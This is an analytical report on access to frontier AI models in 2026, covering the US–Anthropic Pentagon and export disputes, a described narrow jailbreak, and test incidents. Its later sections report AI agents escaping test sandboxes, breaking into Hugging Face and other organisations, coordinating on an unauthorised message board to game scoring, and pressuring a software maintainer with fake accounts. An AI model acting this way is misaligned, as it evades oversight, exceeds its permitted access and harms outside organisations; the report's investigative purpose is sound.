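A country depends on a supplier if the supplier can withdraw something the country needs and can't replace, and the country has no comparable hold over the supplier. The events of September 2026 fit this description closely. AISI was probably the best-connected foreign tester of frontier models, with voluntary agreements and a record of useful work, but it lost access to a new model at a foreign government's request. It had no legal right to access and regained it by lobbying. The Indian Express quotes Narayan as saying that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

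Leicht gives reasons to expect more of this. Developers fear misuse and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one, and either fear leads to stricter checks on customers. Computing power is another limit. A software company could sell one more copy of a program at almost no cost, so a large foreign market had bargaining power. Each additional user of a frontier model takes up scarce chips, so one more buyer's interest counts for less. Leicht also expects a US government that controls access to use it as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade talks. No clear case of that occurred in 2026, though the withholding of models from British testers makes it easier to imagine.

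One reply to the charge is that governments choose their suppliers. ENISA had OpenAI's models while it argued with Anthropic, so the EU was never as exposed as the headlines suggested. Having another supplier helps when one company is being difficult, but it helps much less against Washington, whose request in September covered both OpenAI and Anthropic.

A government could turn to Chinese models instead. Many of them are open-weight, so once a government has downloaded one, nobody can withdraw it, and the government can run it without sending its data abroad. But it still has to wait for the developer to publish the next version, and Chinese models have been months behind on cyber tasks. It also needs a large number of advanced chips, most of which American companies design. And Chinese developers answer to the Chinese state, which could restrict publication if it came to see the country's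 best models as a security asset. A country that can use both American and Chinese models has some bargaining power, but its choice is still limited to suppliers in those two countries.

Almost no one can build an independent model, because training a frontier model takes computing power that most national governments don't have. A village can build its own wireless network because radio equipment is cheap and the designs are known. Mbaya describes how residents of Mankosi, a rural community in South Africa's Eastern Cape where commercial operators saw little profit, worked with university researchers to build a solar-powered network. They now run their own internet provider.

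Some countries have something to trade for access. Australia is one of a handful of countries that Anthropic is considering as a second location for the data centres where it trains models, according to HeadTopics. A government that hosts such a centre could ask for guaranteed access in return. It would become less dependent in exchange for land, energy and water, the resources that Hao's Chilean interviewees did not want to give away.

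### Rules made elsewhere

*Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, by the Indonesian adviser Tuhu Nugraha in Modern Diplomacy, applies the older arguments directly to Mythos. Nugraha argues that poorer countries get less warning and less time to prepare because the early testing happens in a few places. He also says they have little say over what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. In his account, they enter as users or markets and have to manage consequences that others set in motion.

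The second point is accurate for Glasswing. The US government is the only government among the groups that Anthropic says it consulted before the June expansion. Anthropic's estimate of 100 million people affected also makes the utilities of small countries look unimportant, because it counts people worldwide.

The criteria published in October are fairer than this suggests. A testing firm applying for the middle tier can show an accreditation, and Anthropic's examples include CHECK, a British government scheme, and FedRAMP, an American one. Firms in Lagos or Lima are unlikely to have either. But a recent credit for finding a vulnerability is enough by itself, and a researcher anywhere can earn one by reporting a flaw. An individual applying for the lowest tier needs a government photo ID and a phone with a camera. The greater obstacles are probably practical. An approved organisation needs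 a paid plan and has to keep up with the security requirements, which become stricter on 15 December.

Defenders of the developers can point out that wealthy allies were excluded too, and that access didn't simply divide former colonial powers from former colonies. Britain, Australia and the EU had no more say over the April list than Ghana did, and several of the countries left off it are former colonial powers. India, the largest of Britain's former colonies, was reportedly on the June list with France and the Netherlands.

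The reply is weaker on what happened afterwards. Britain lost access to new models in September, but it had a minister who could take the matter to Washington, and it was testing them again about a month later. The EU took a little over three months to obtain Mythos 5. The Congolese had no access to even the public model until their ministry approached the company, and most of the world never knew there was a negotiation to join. All these governments had to accept a decision made in the United States, but some were much more able than others to change it.

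### A justifying mission

Colonial powers usually claimed to be doing good. Couldry and Mejias include such claims in their definition. Hao finds a modern equivalent in the promise that advanced AI will benefit all of humanity, which companies use to excuse present harms. She also notes that developers often present themselves as the good empire that has to win before a bad one does.

Anthropic's launch announcement partly fits this pattern. In it, the company described securing critical software as a priority for democratic states and called for the United States and its allies to keep their lead in AI. But commercial importance and existing relationships explain the list of countries better than democracy does. Except for India, the countries that the Financial Times named are rich and closely tied to the United States. Brazil, Indonesia, Ghana and South Africa all have elected governments,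 but none of them was on the list by June.

One important difference is that colonial officials claimed the people they ruled were unfit to govern themselves, whereas Anthropic's argument is about attackers. The British tests of Mythos Preview confirmed that the danger it describes is real. A justification can serve a company's interest and still be correct. A sensible test is whether the restrictions follow the risk. Anthropic opened the lower tiers to applications in October, as a company worried mainly about misuse would do once it had better checks.

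The exclusion of AISI is harder to reconcile with the mission. A safety tester is one of the safest users a model can have, and its findings help everyone who has to defend against the model, so fear of misuse doesn't explain why it should wait. The US government reportedly wanted the models withheld until an American review was complete, which is about national control. The government is at least as responsible for the exclusion as Anthropic.

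### What people in excluded countries gain anyway

The most important reply to the charge is that repairs to shared software reach users in other countries. *The code that hacks itself* (Mafinyani, 2026) says that South African banks run on the same components as banks elsewhere, such as the encryption library OpenSSL and the video library FFmpeg. The paper treats this as a danger, because one exploit could work against many banks at once. But banks that share components also share repairs, such as the fix for a flaw in FFmpeg that had survived for 16 years until Mythos Preview found it. Swift's membership of Glasswing may bring similar benefits to payments, since banks in more than 200 countries and territories use its network.

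The benefit doesn't extend to software that an organisation has modified for itself. Mafinyani describes modern banking apps built on decades-old mainframe programs, which each bank has customised. No outsider will search that code, and the bank has no access to a model that could search it. Organisations that update slowly also benefit later.

The choice of vendor also matters. Huawei has built a large share of Africa's mobile networks, and it is one of the Chinese firms in Mosk's comparison group, whose disclosures did not rise as the selected firms' did. A network operator in Tanzania or Zambia may therefore miss part of the benefit because of a dispute between the United States and China.

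Another reply, which has some merit, is that access would achieve little in countries without enough people to fix what a model finds. In the recent breach at Standard Bank, one of South Africa's largest banks, intruders spent three weeks in internal administrative systems and took 1.2 terabytes of data, including identity and card numbers. According to Mafinyani, they used well-understood methods. Better monitoring would probably have helped more than a model that finds obscure flaws. Anthropic's own experience also supports this reply. When Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission in October, it admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, despite the many flaws its partners had found.

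But a shortage of staff is a poor reason to refuse anyone access. The same announcement introduced a programme that sends engineers along with the models to operators of critical infrastructure, so Anthropic knows it can provide both together. Models can also do some of the missing work. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, and a small security team may gain more from this help than a large one. Because of the staff shortage, though, adding a country to the access list would be a weak remedy by itself.

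### Rivalry and neglect

Colonialism is an awkward word both for Chinese firms' lack of access to Mythos and for Congolese users' past lack of access to Claude. Anthropic decided that Chinese firms shouldn't have Mythos. Nobody has explained why Congolese users lacked Claude, and nobody at Anthropic may have thought about it for very long.

China has its own frontier developers, sells network equipment and AI models around the world, and requires vendors to report security flaws to the state. Couldry and Mejias count it among the colonising powers. Excluding China from access resembles an arms embargo between rivals. The argument over it is about security, specifically whether it slows Chinese attackers enough to justify the harm to people who use Chinese routers and cameras.

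Neglect looks more like the behaviour of the telephone companies that didn't think Mankosi was worth serving. Entering a new market requires legal work, support and computing power, and a developer may expect little revenue from a poor country. Such a country can be left out for years without any hostile intent, and nobody owes it a reason because nobody made a formal decision. Mbaya's account is valuable here because the people it describes already had the devices and the skill, and lacked only the platform owner's approval. Neglect is also much easier to correct than rivalry. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos, Anthropic wrote that it intended to extend its geographical reach much further, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

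The two kinds of exclusion can overlap. The 22 countries in the new American chip rule come from Country Group D:5, a list of states under US arms embargoes that has long included the Democratic Republic of Congo because of the armed conflict there. A developer's lawyer might well keep a product out of such a country from caution, without wishing to harm it. If that is what happened, Congolese students and hospitals went without a chatbot because of a policy about weapons, and Anthropic could easily have given an official explanation.

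### The East India Company comparison

Stanger's comparison fails in one obvious respect, because Anthropic does not use force. The East India Company's army defeated the Mughal emperor, who in 1765 granted the Company the right to collect revenue in Bengal. Peasants there could not refuse to pay. Anthropic collects no taxes and rules no territory, and a bank it refuses can hire human testers, buy a weaker model or ask OpenAI. Most excluded countries have too little contact with Anthropic, which is the opposite of Bengal's problem with the Company.

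Stanger emphasises exit, writing that the ability to leave a system makes a person a citizen rather than a subject. By that standard, most users of frontier AI in 2026 fall somewhere in between, because they can leave, but only for a tool that is months behind. She also accepts that developers should ask people to prove their identity and location before using the most dangerous capabilities. So she objects to the lack of a public decision, and a programme like Anthropic's three tiers could satisfy her if someone other than the company and a security agency wrote the rules.

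The comparison is more useful when applied to governments. The East India Company began as a trading firm, took on public functions one at a time and grew so powerful that Parliament began to supervise it in the 1770s. In 1858, after a large rebellion, the Crown took over the government of India. Indians still had no vote, and their new rulers answered to Parliament in London. Foreign users of frontier AI have a similar reason to be wary when Washington takes over decisions from a private developer. Americans can at least complain to a member of Congress. A bank in Nairobi or a tester in London would go from dealing with a company that wants customers to dealing with a government that may have other uses for the access list. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the government kept the allies waiting longest.

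## Conflicts between developers and the US government in 2026

The Trump administration clashed with Anthropic twice in the first half of 2026, in February over what the Pentagon could do with Claude and in June over whom Anthropic could supply. Both conflicts bear on the claim that frontier developers answer to nobody, since a company doesn't have final authority if a government can shut off access to its products in an evening.

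### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Under the terms described in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. For months the Pentagon raised no objection. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

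That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording to be included in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude could not yet be trusted to run lethal weapons without human control, and the company is well placed to judge its own product. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon's complaint is stronger here, because the company wanted to forbid something that Congress had not.

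Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and would never let them hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that military decisions belong to the government, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

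The Pentagon's best evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations comes from a meeting in December 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic may well have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation would have seen it as asking a company for permission.

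### The "supply chain risk" designation

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors, suppliers and partners to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a company making army boots from using Claude to answer customer emails. But the government's lawyers later told the court that contractors would not lose Pentagon work for using Claude elsewhere in their business, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* from March.

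Formal letters dated 3 March followed, based on two statutes. The older statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress wrote this statute out of concern about attacks through a globalised technology industry. The government had never before used it against an American company.

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had helped raise the risk.

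The evidence in court did not support the fear of sabotage. Anthropic hands over a finished model, after which it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Even the two disputed limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Michael's conduct also undermined the memorandum. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

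### Two courts and two statutes

Because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
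| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| View of the designation | Retaliation for criticism, without fair process or legal basis | Within the secretary's authority |
| What the Pentagon may do | Choose another supplier, but not enforce the February orders | Remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that no law allowed Hegseth to make contractors boycott a company. Lin (2026) wrote in the March order that the Pentagon remained free to switch to other AI providers, and she never required it to keep buying Claude.

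The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk after deciding that the company's motive did not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The two judges in the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic, which admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, would design the model to refuse work the department considered authorised. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

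The majority's worry is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivering it, because the company still trains the next version, and training can make a model refuse requests. In a similar case in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though nobody suggested malice and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. However, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before use, so they could probably detect such refusals and decline the version. The worry is therefore a better reason for changing suppliers than for labeling one a security risk.

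On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and supplied the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive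 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### A private veto or an ordinary refusal

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Americans elect the president and Congress to decide what the armed forces may do, and they did not elect Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a more careful version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier taking on critical work while keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a real problem once a department relies on the product. The Pentagon gave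 itself about six months to remove Claude, so it could not have switched to a rival immediately if a dispute had broken out during a war.

Anthropic's supporters see the company as a supplier that lawfully refused to allow a use of its technology. It had stated its terms in advance, the Pentagon had worked under them for months, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The dispute also differs from the reported Starlink order of 2022, because Anthropic could not have cut troops off during a battle.

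The second reading fits the facts of February better. Anthropic was not yet a gatekeeper for the Pentagon, since Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors. He could have let the contract lapse. Instead, the government tried to drive away Anthropic's private customers too, and the company put the cost at billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Two months later, the government's reading had become more plausible. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and the National Security Agency and NASA soon began deploying it, according to news reports that Lin cited. Meanwhile, the administration was defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk. If only one company can supply such a model, its refusal to allow a use comes much closer to the veto that Hegseth described. Elected officials would then have good reason to want rules that bind the supplier, though punishing the company for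 speaking to the press would still be a poor substitute for them.

### From a voluntary review to an order

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of new AI models. It set up a framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Developers' participation was voluntary, and officials were still designing the framework when they began to restrict models later that month (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

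Experts discussed the order the next day at an event covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). Amy Robertson of MITRE, a defence contractor, thought 30 days might be enough to find some of the worst problems but not to prepare defenders for them. Daniel Castro, who heads a technology think tank, noted that the order explicitly rejected an approval process like the one for new medicines, but he worried that a later administration could turn the framework into one.

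The current administration acted faster and used a different law. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed letter", signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department require one company to get a licence for particular exports without writing a rule for the whole industry. Congress has also exempted export controls from the usual requirement to publish draft rules for comment, and from most of the ordinary grounds on which companies can challenge agencies in court. A customer abroad who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but not the model itself. The law firm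 called the order unprecedented because it extended export controls to providing this kind of access as well as to AI models themselves.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export", a long-standing concept in export law. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country.

### The disputed jailbreak

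The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had told it verbally about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. As the company understood it, the user asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. A model has to find flaws before it can fix them, so the request could in principle give an attacker a list of targets.

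Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and concluded that it exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic called the technique a narrow jailbreak, one that releases a little forbidden help in specific circumstances. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AISI, had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of attack skills. Anthropic believed that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, and argued that if one such gap justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

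This account comes from the developer, which has an interest in how the evidence against its product is described, but some outside opinion supports it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. He told reporters that he had found no risk that wasn't also present in other public models, including Chinese ones, and that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order.

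Officials had some reason to be nervous. In April, Anthropic had told Washington that a model of this class was too dangerous to release. In June it sold one to the public, with filters as the main barrier to misuse. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said that Amodei had in effect come to Washington in April and announced that he had built a cyber weapon. Anyone who believed the April warning would take a way around the filters seriously. The two sides also had no common measure of how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic later acknowledged that no agreed framework for this existed, and published a draft of one. These reasons do not explain why the government could not give the company its evidence in writing.

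### Why Americans lost access too

The order applied only to foreigners, yet Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. A payment card and an email address don't establish a customer's nationality. An IP address gives a rough location, but it doesn't show that an engineer in Texas is Canadian or that a tourist in Spain is American.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes a harder problem with business customers. Many companies connect Claude to their own software, so a sales platform or coding tool might automatically send requests to Fable 5 on behalf of hundreds of employees, while Anthropic sees a single corporate account. Only the employer could find out which employees were foreign nationals, and it might not know which of its tools were using the restricted model. Some requests also come from automated agents working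 for several people at once. The law firm advised companies to map these tools, users and agents, which would have taken many of them weeks.

Anthropic had one evening to comply with the US government's order, which was aimed at foreigners. It could have kept serving customers whose staff it knew to be entirely American, but any mistake would have broken export law. American security teams therefore lost access to the models too.

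### How access came back

The government relented in stages, first letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers on 26 June. Lutnick wrote to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the same underlying model with more safeguards. Officials may have allowed Mythos 5 back first because they trusted a short list of known users more than filters, which is also how Anthropic had justified Glasswing.

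OpenAI announced its own restriction a few hours before Anthropic's news. At the administration's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 government-approved customers, whom it did not name. OpenAI said the model didn't cross the company's own threshold for dangerous capability, and that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

No published order required OpenAI to agree. But two weeks earlier its main competitor had lost two products in one evening, so a request from the same administration carried an obvious threat. Trump had described the review as voluntary on 2 June, but by the end of the month it was hard to decline in practice. Lori Trahan, the congresswoman who later took up Australia's case, objected that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

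On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the directive. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", even for deemed exports. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic described closer cooperation with the government on pre-release testing, information sharing and research, and said it was developing a common standard for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

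Lutnick's public explanation went well beyond jailbreaks. He wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. That is harder for a developer to test than whether a particular jailbreak still works, because the developer can't know in advance what a government will count as American interests.

### Whether state control answers the charge

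The directive disproves the simplest form of the charge, that no outsider can stop a frontier developer. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic within hours, without first going to court. Anthropic faced expensive consequences, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

The rest of his definition fits badly. Anthropic had to explain itself, but in private talks with officials who had not published the standard they were applying. Its customers had no part in the talks, though some had lost a tool they used to protect other people. Nobody knew the rules beforehand either, so on 9 June Anthropic could not have learned from any rule that Fable 5 would need a licence three days later.

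The Pentagon dispute came closer to being fully examined in public, mostly because it went to court. The government had to produce the record behind its decision, and the public learned how little it contained. Anthropic's private emails also became public, so outsiders know far more about why it refused the Pentagon two uses of Claude than about why it rejected any applicant to Glasswing. The export dispute ended in negotiation and produced no comparable record. A company that has just lost its two newest products and is preparing to sell shares to the public has good reason to settle quickly and stay on good terms with the government.

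Even a lawsuit might not have helped in time. In April, an appeals court left the Pentagon's designation in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. Courts often defer to the executive on national security, and an official who wants to avoid scrutiny can usually describe a decision about cyber tools as a national security matter.

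Lin found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic in February, which raises the question of whether its June directive taking the company's products offline was another reprisal. No published evidence shows that it was, and the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol suggest otherwise, because OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. But the department published neither criteria nor evidence, so outsiders can't rule out a reprisal. Since June, Trump has also floated the idea of the government owning part of the leading AI companies. If it did, officials deciding which developer could sell its newest model would affect the value of the government's own shares.

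State control has advantages over a company's own judgement. A government has intelligence about attackers that no developer can gather, and it doesn't lose sales by delaying a product. Congress can change the law, and American voters can replace the president. But these checks are slow, and only Americans can use them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, even from allies.

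In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic asked for the power to block unsafe releases to rest on a statutory process that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Vaibhav Garg, a security researcher at the internet provider Comcast, had made a similar point about private lists at the Broadband Breakfast event. He compared the situation to the 1990s, when the industry had to work out how to disclose vulnerabilities, and called for a public, coordinated way of extending access. Anthropic and Garg objected to different gatekeepers, but both objections arise because the people who depend on a decision cannot find out how it was made.

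Developers also kept their own discretion after the government became involved. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 Sol in late June needed approval from both OpenAI and the administration. Anthropic's top tier has worked in much the same way since October. A second reviewer may catch a bad applicant that the first one missed. But either can refuse, and an applicant that gets no answer may not know which one to ask.

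## Break-ins by the developers' own models

Developers restrict access to powerful models, and governments review that access, to keep the models away from dangerous users. In 2026 several models broke into outside systems while developers or a government institute were testing them, with no dangerous user involved. This matters for the gatekeeper argument because vetting customers doesn't protect anyone from a model that its developer can't contain.

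### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off its usual filters to see the models' full ability. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to security tests.

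Hugging Face, which was the first to notice the intrusion, stopped it, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

By then OpenAI had already missed several warnings. The table follows the technical report that OpenAI later published.

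| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but testing went on |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a security test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed some flaws and resumed security tests on 7 July |
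| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Began an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | Announced the incident |

OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. Its first announcement was more flattering, saying that its security team had discovered the unusual activity and then connected with Hugging Face's team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. That account is accurate about the alert of 19 July, but OpenAI did not link the alert to Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face had gone public.

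The public learned the details slowly. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report and OpenAI had published seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Fortune). OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August. The company says it has notified the other organisations affected, but its technical report refers to one of them only as "Organization 1", so that organisation's customers can't tell that the report concerns them.

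Hugging Face could in principle press its criminal complaint or sue, but neither option suits the case well. Hacking offences generally require someone to have intended the break-in, and Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent.

### Anthropic, the British institute, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The intrusions went back to April, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity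 Tests* (2026), so the oldest had gone undisclosed for at least three months.

Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. Unaware of the intrusions, they could not complain, repair the damage or warn their customers, so any remedy depended on Anthropic looking for the problem and admitting it.

The search also missed a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September after widening the search to 481 million transcripts and finding no others, Infosecurity Magazine reported. *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) attributes all four cases to the same immediate cause, a mistake by an outside testing partner that left the models connected to the internet. But in September Anthropic also blamed the models, which had discounted evidence that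 the systems they encountered were real. This contradicted its explanation in July, as noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* pointed out. Both explanations came from investigations that Anthropic conducted itself within six weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident while testing Mythos 5 in July. AISI had given the model internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, and had its security filters off, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI reported the incident on 4 August and said it had caused no harm. AISI and Anthropic each analysed what went wrong, even though AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model. The maintainer could at least complain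 to a public body that answers to ministers, but had no more say in the test beforehand than Hugging Face did.

Meta said in early August that its AI had hacked another company, a case that Woodward and Rogoyski mention. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Since more than one developer is involved, carelessness at one company can't be the whole explanation.

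### What METR could see

OpenAI let three outsiders examine part of the Hugging Face incident: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

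The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Few outsiders have seen this much of a developer's internal data. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not query the research model that had done most of the damage because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

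OpenAI had also invited the investigators, at first for two days on its premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them several times as many records. OpenAI set the period under study at 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents. The inquiry did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs. The investigators could therefore explain why agents attacked Hugging Face, but not judge why staff had let the test continue on 27 June.

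OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to describe these terms, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They needed the credits because they had far too much material to read in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did much of the analysis, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

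Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again. They said this concern had affected some of their decisions in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not depend on being invited back.

According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a full investigation should also trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's fixes would work. Anthropic has given METR wider access for its own four incidents, including access to records from outside the period in question and to staff who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only with Anthropic's consent. In Bovens's terms, both companies have faced real questions, but they chose the forum and could decline to invite it back.

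### California's suit against OpenAI

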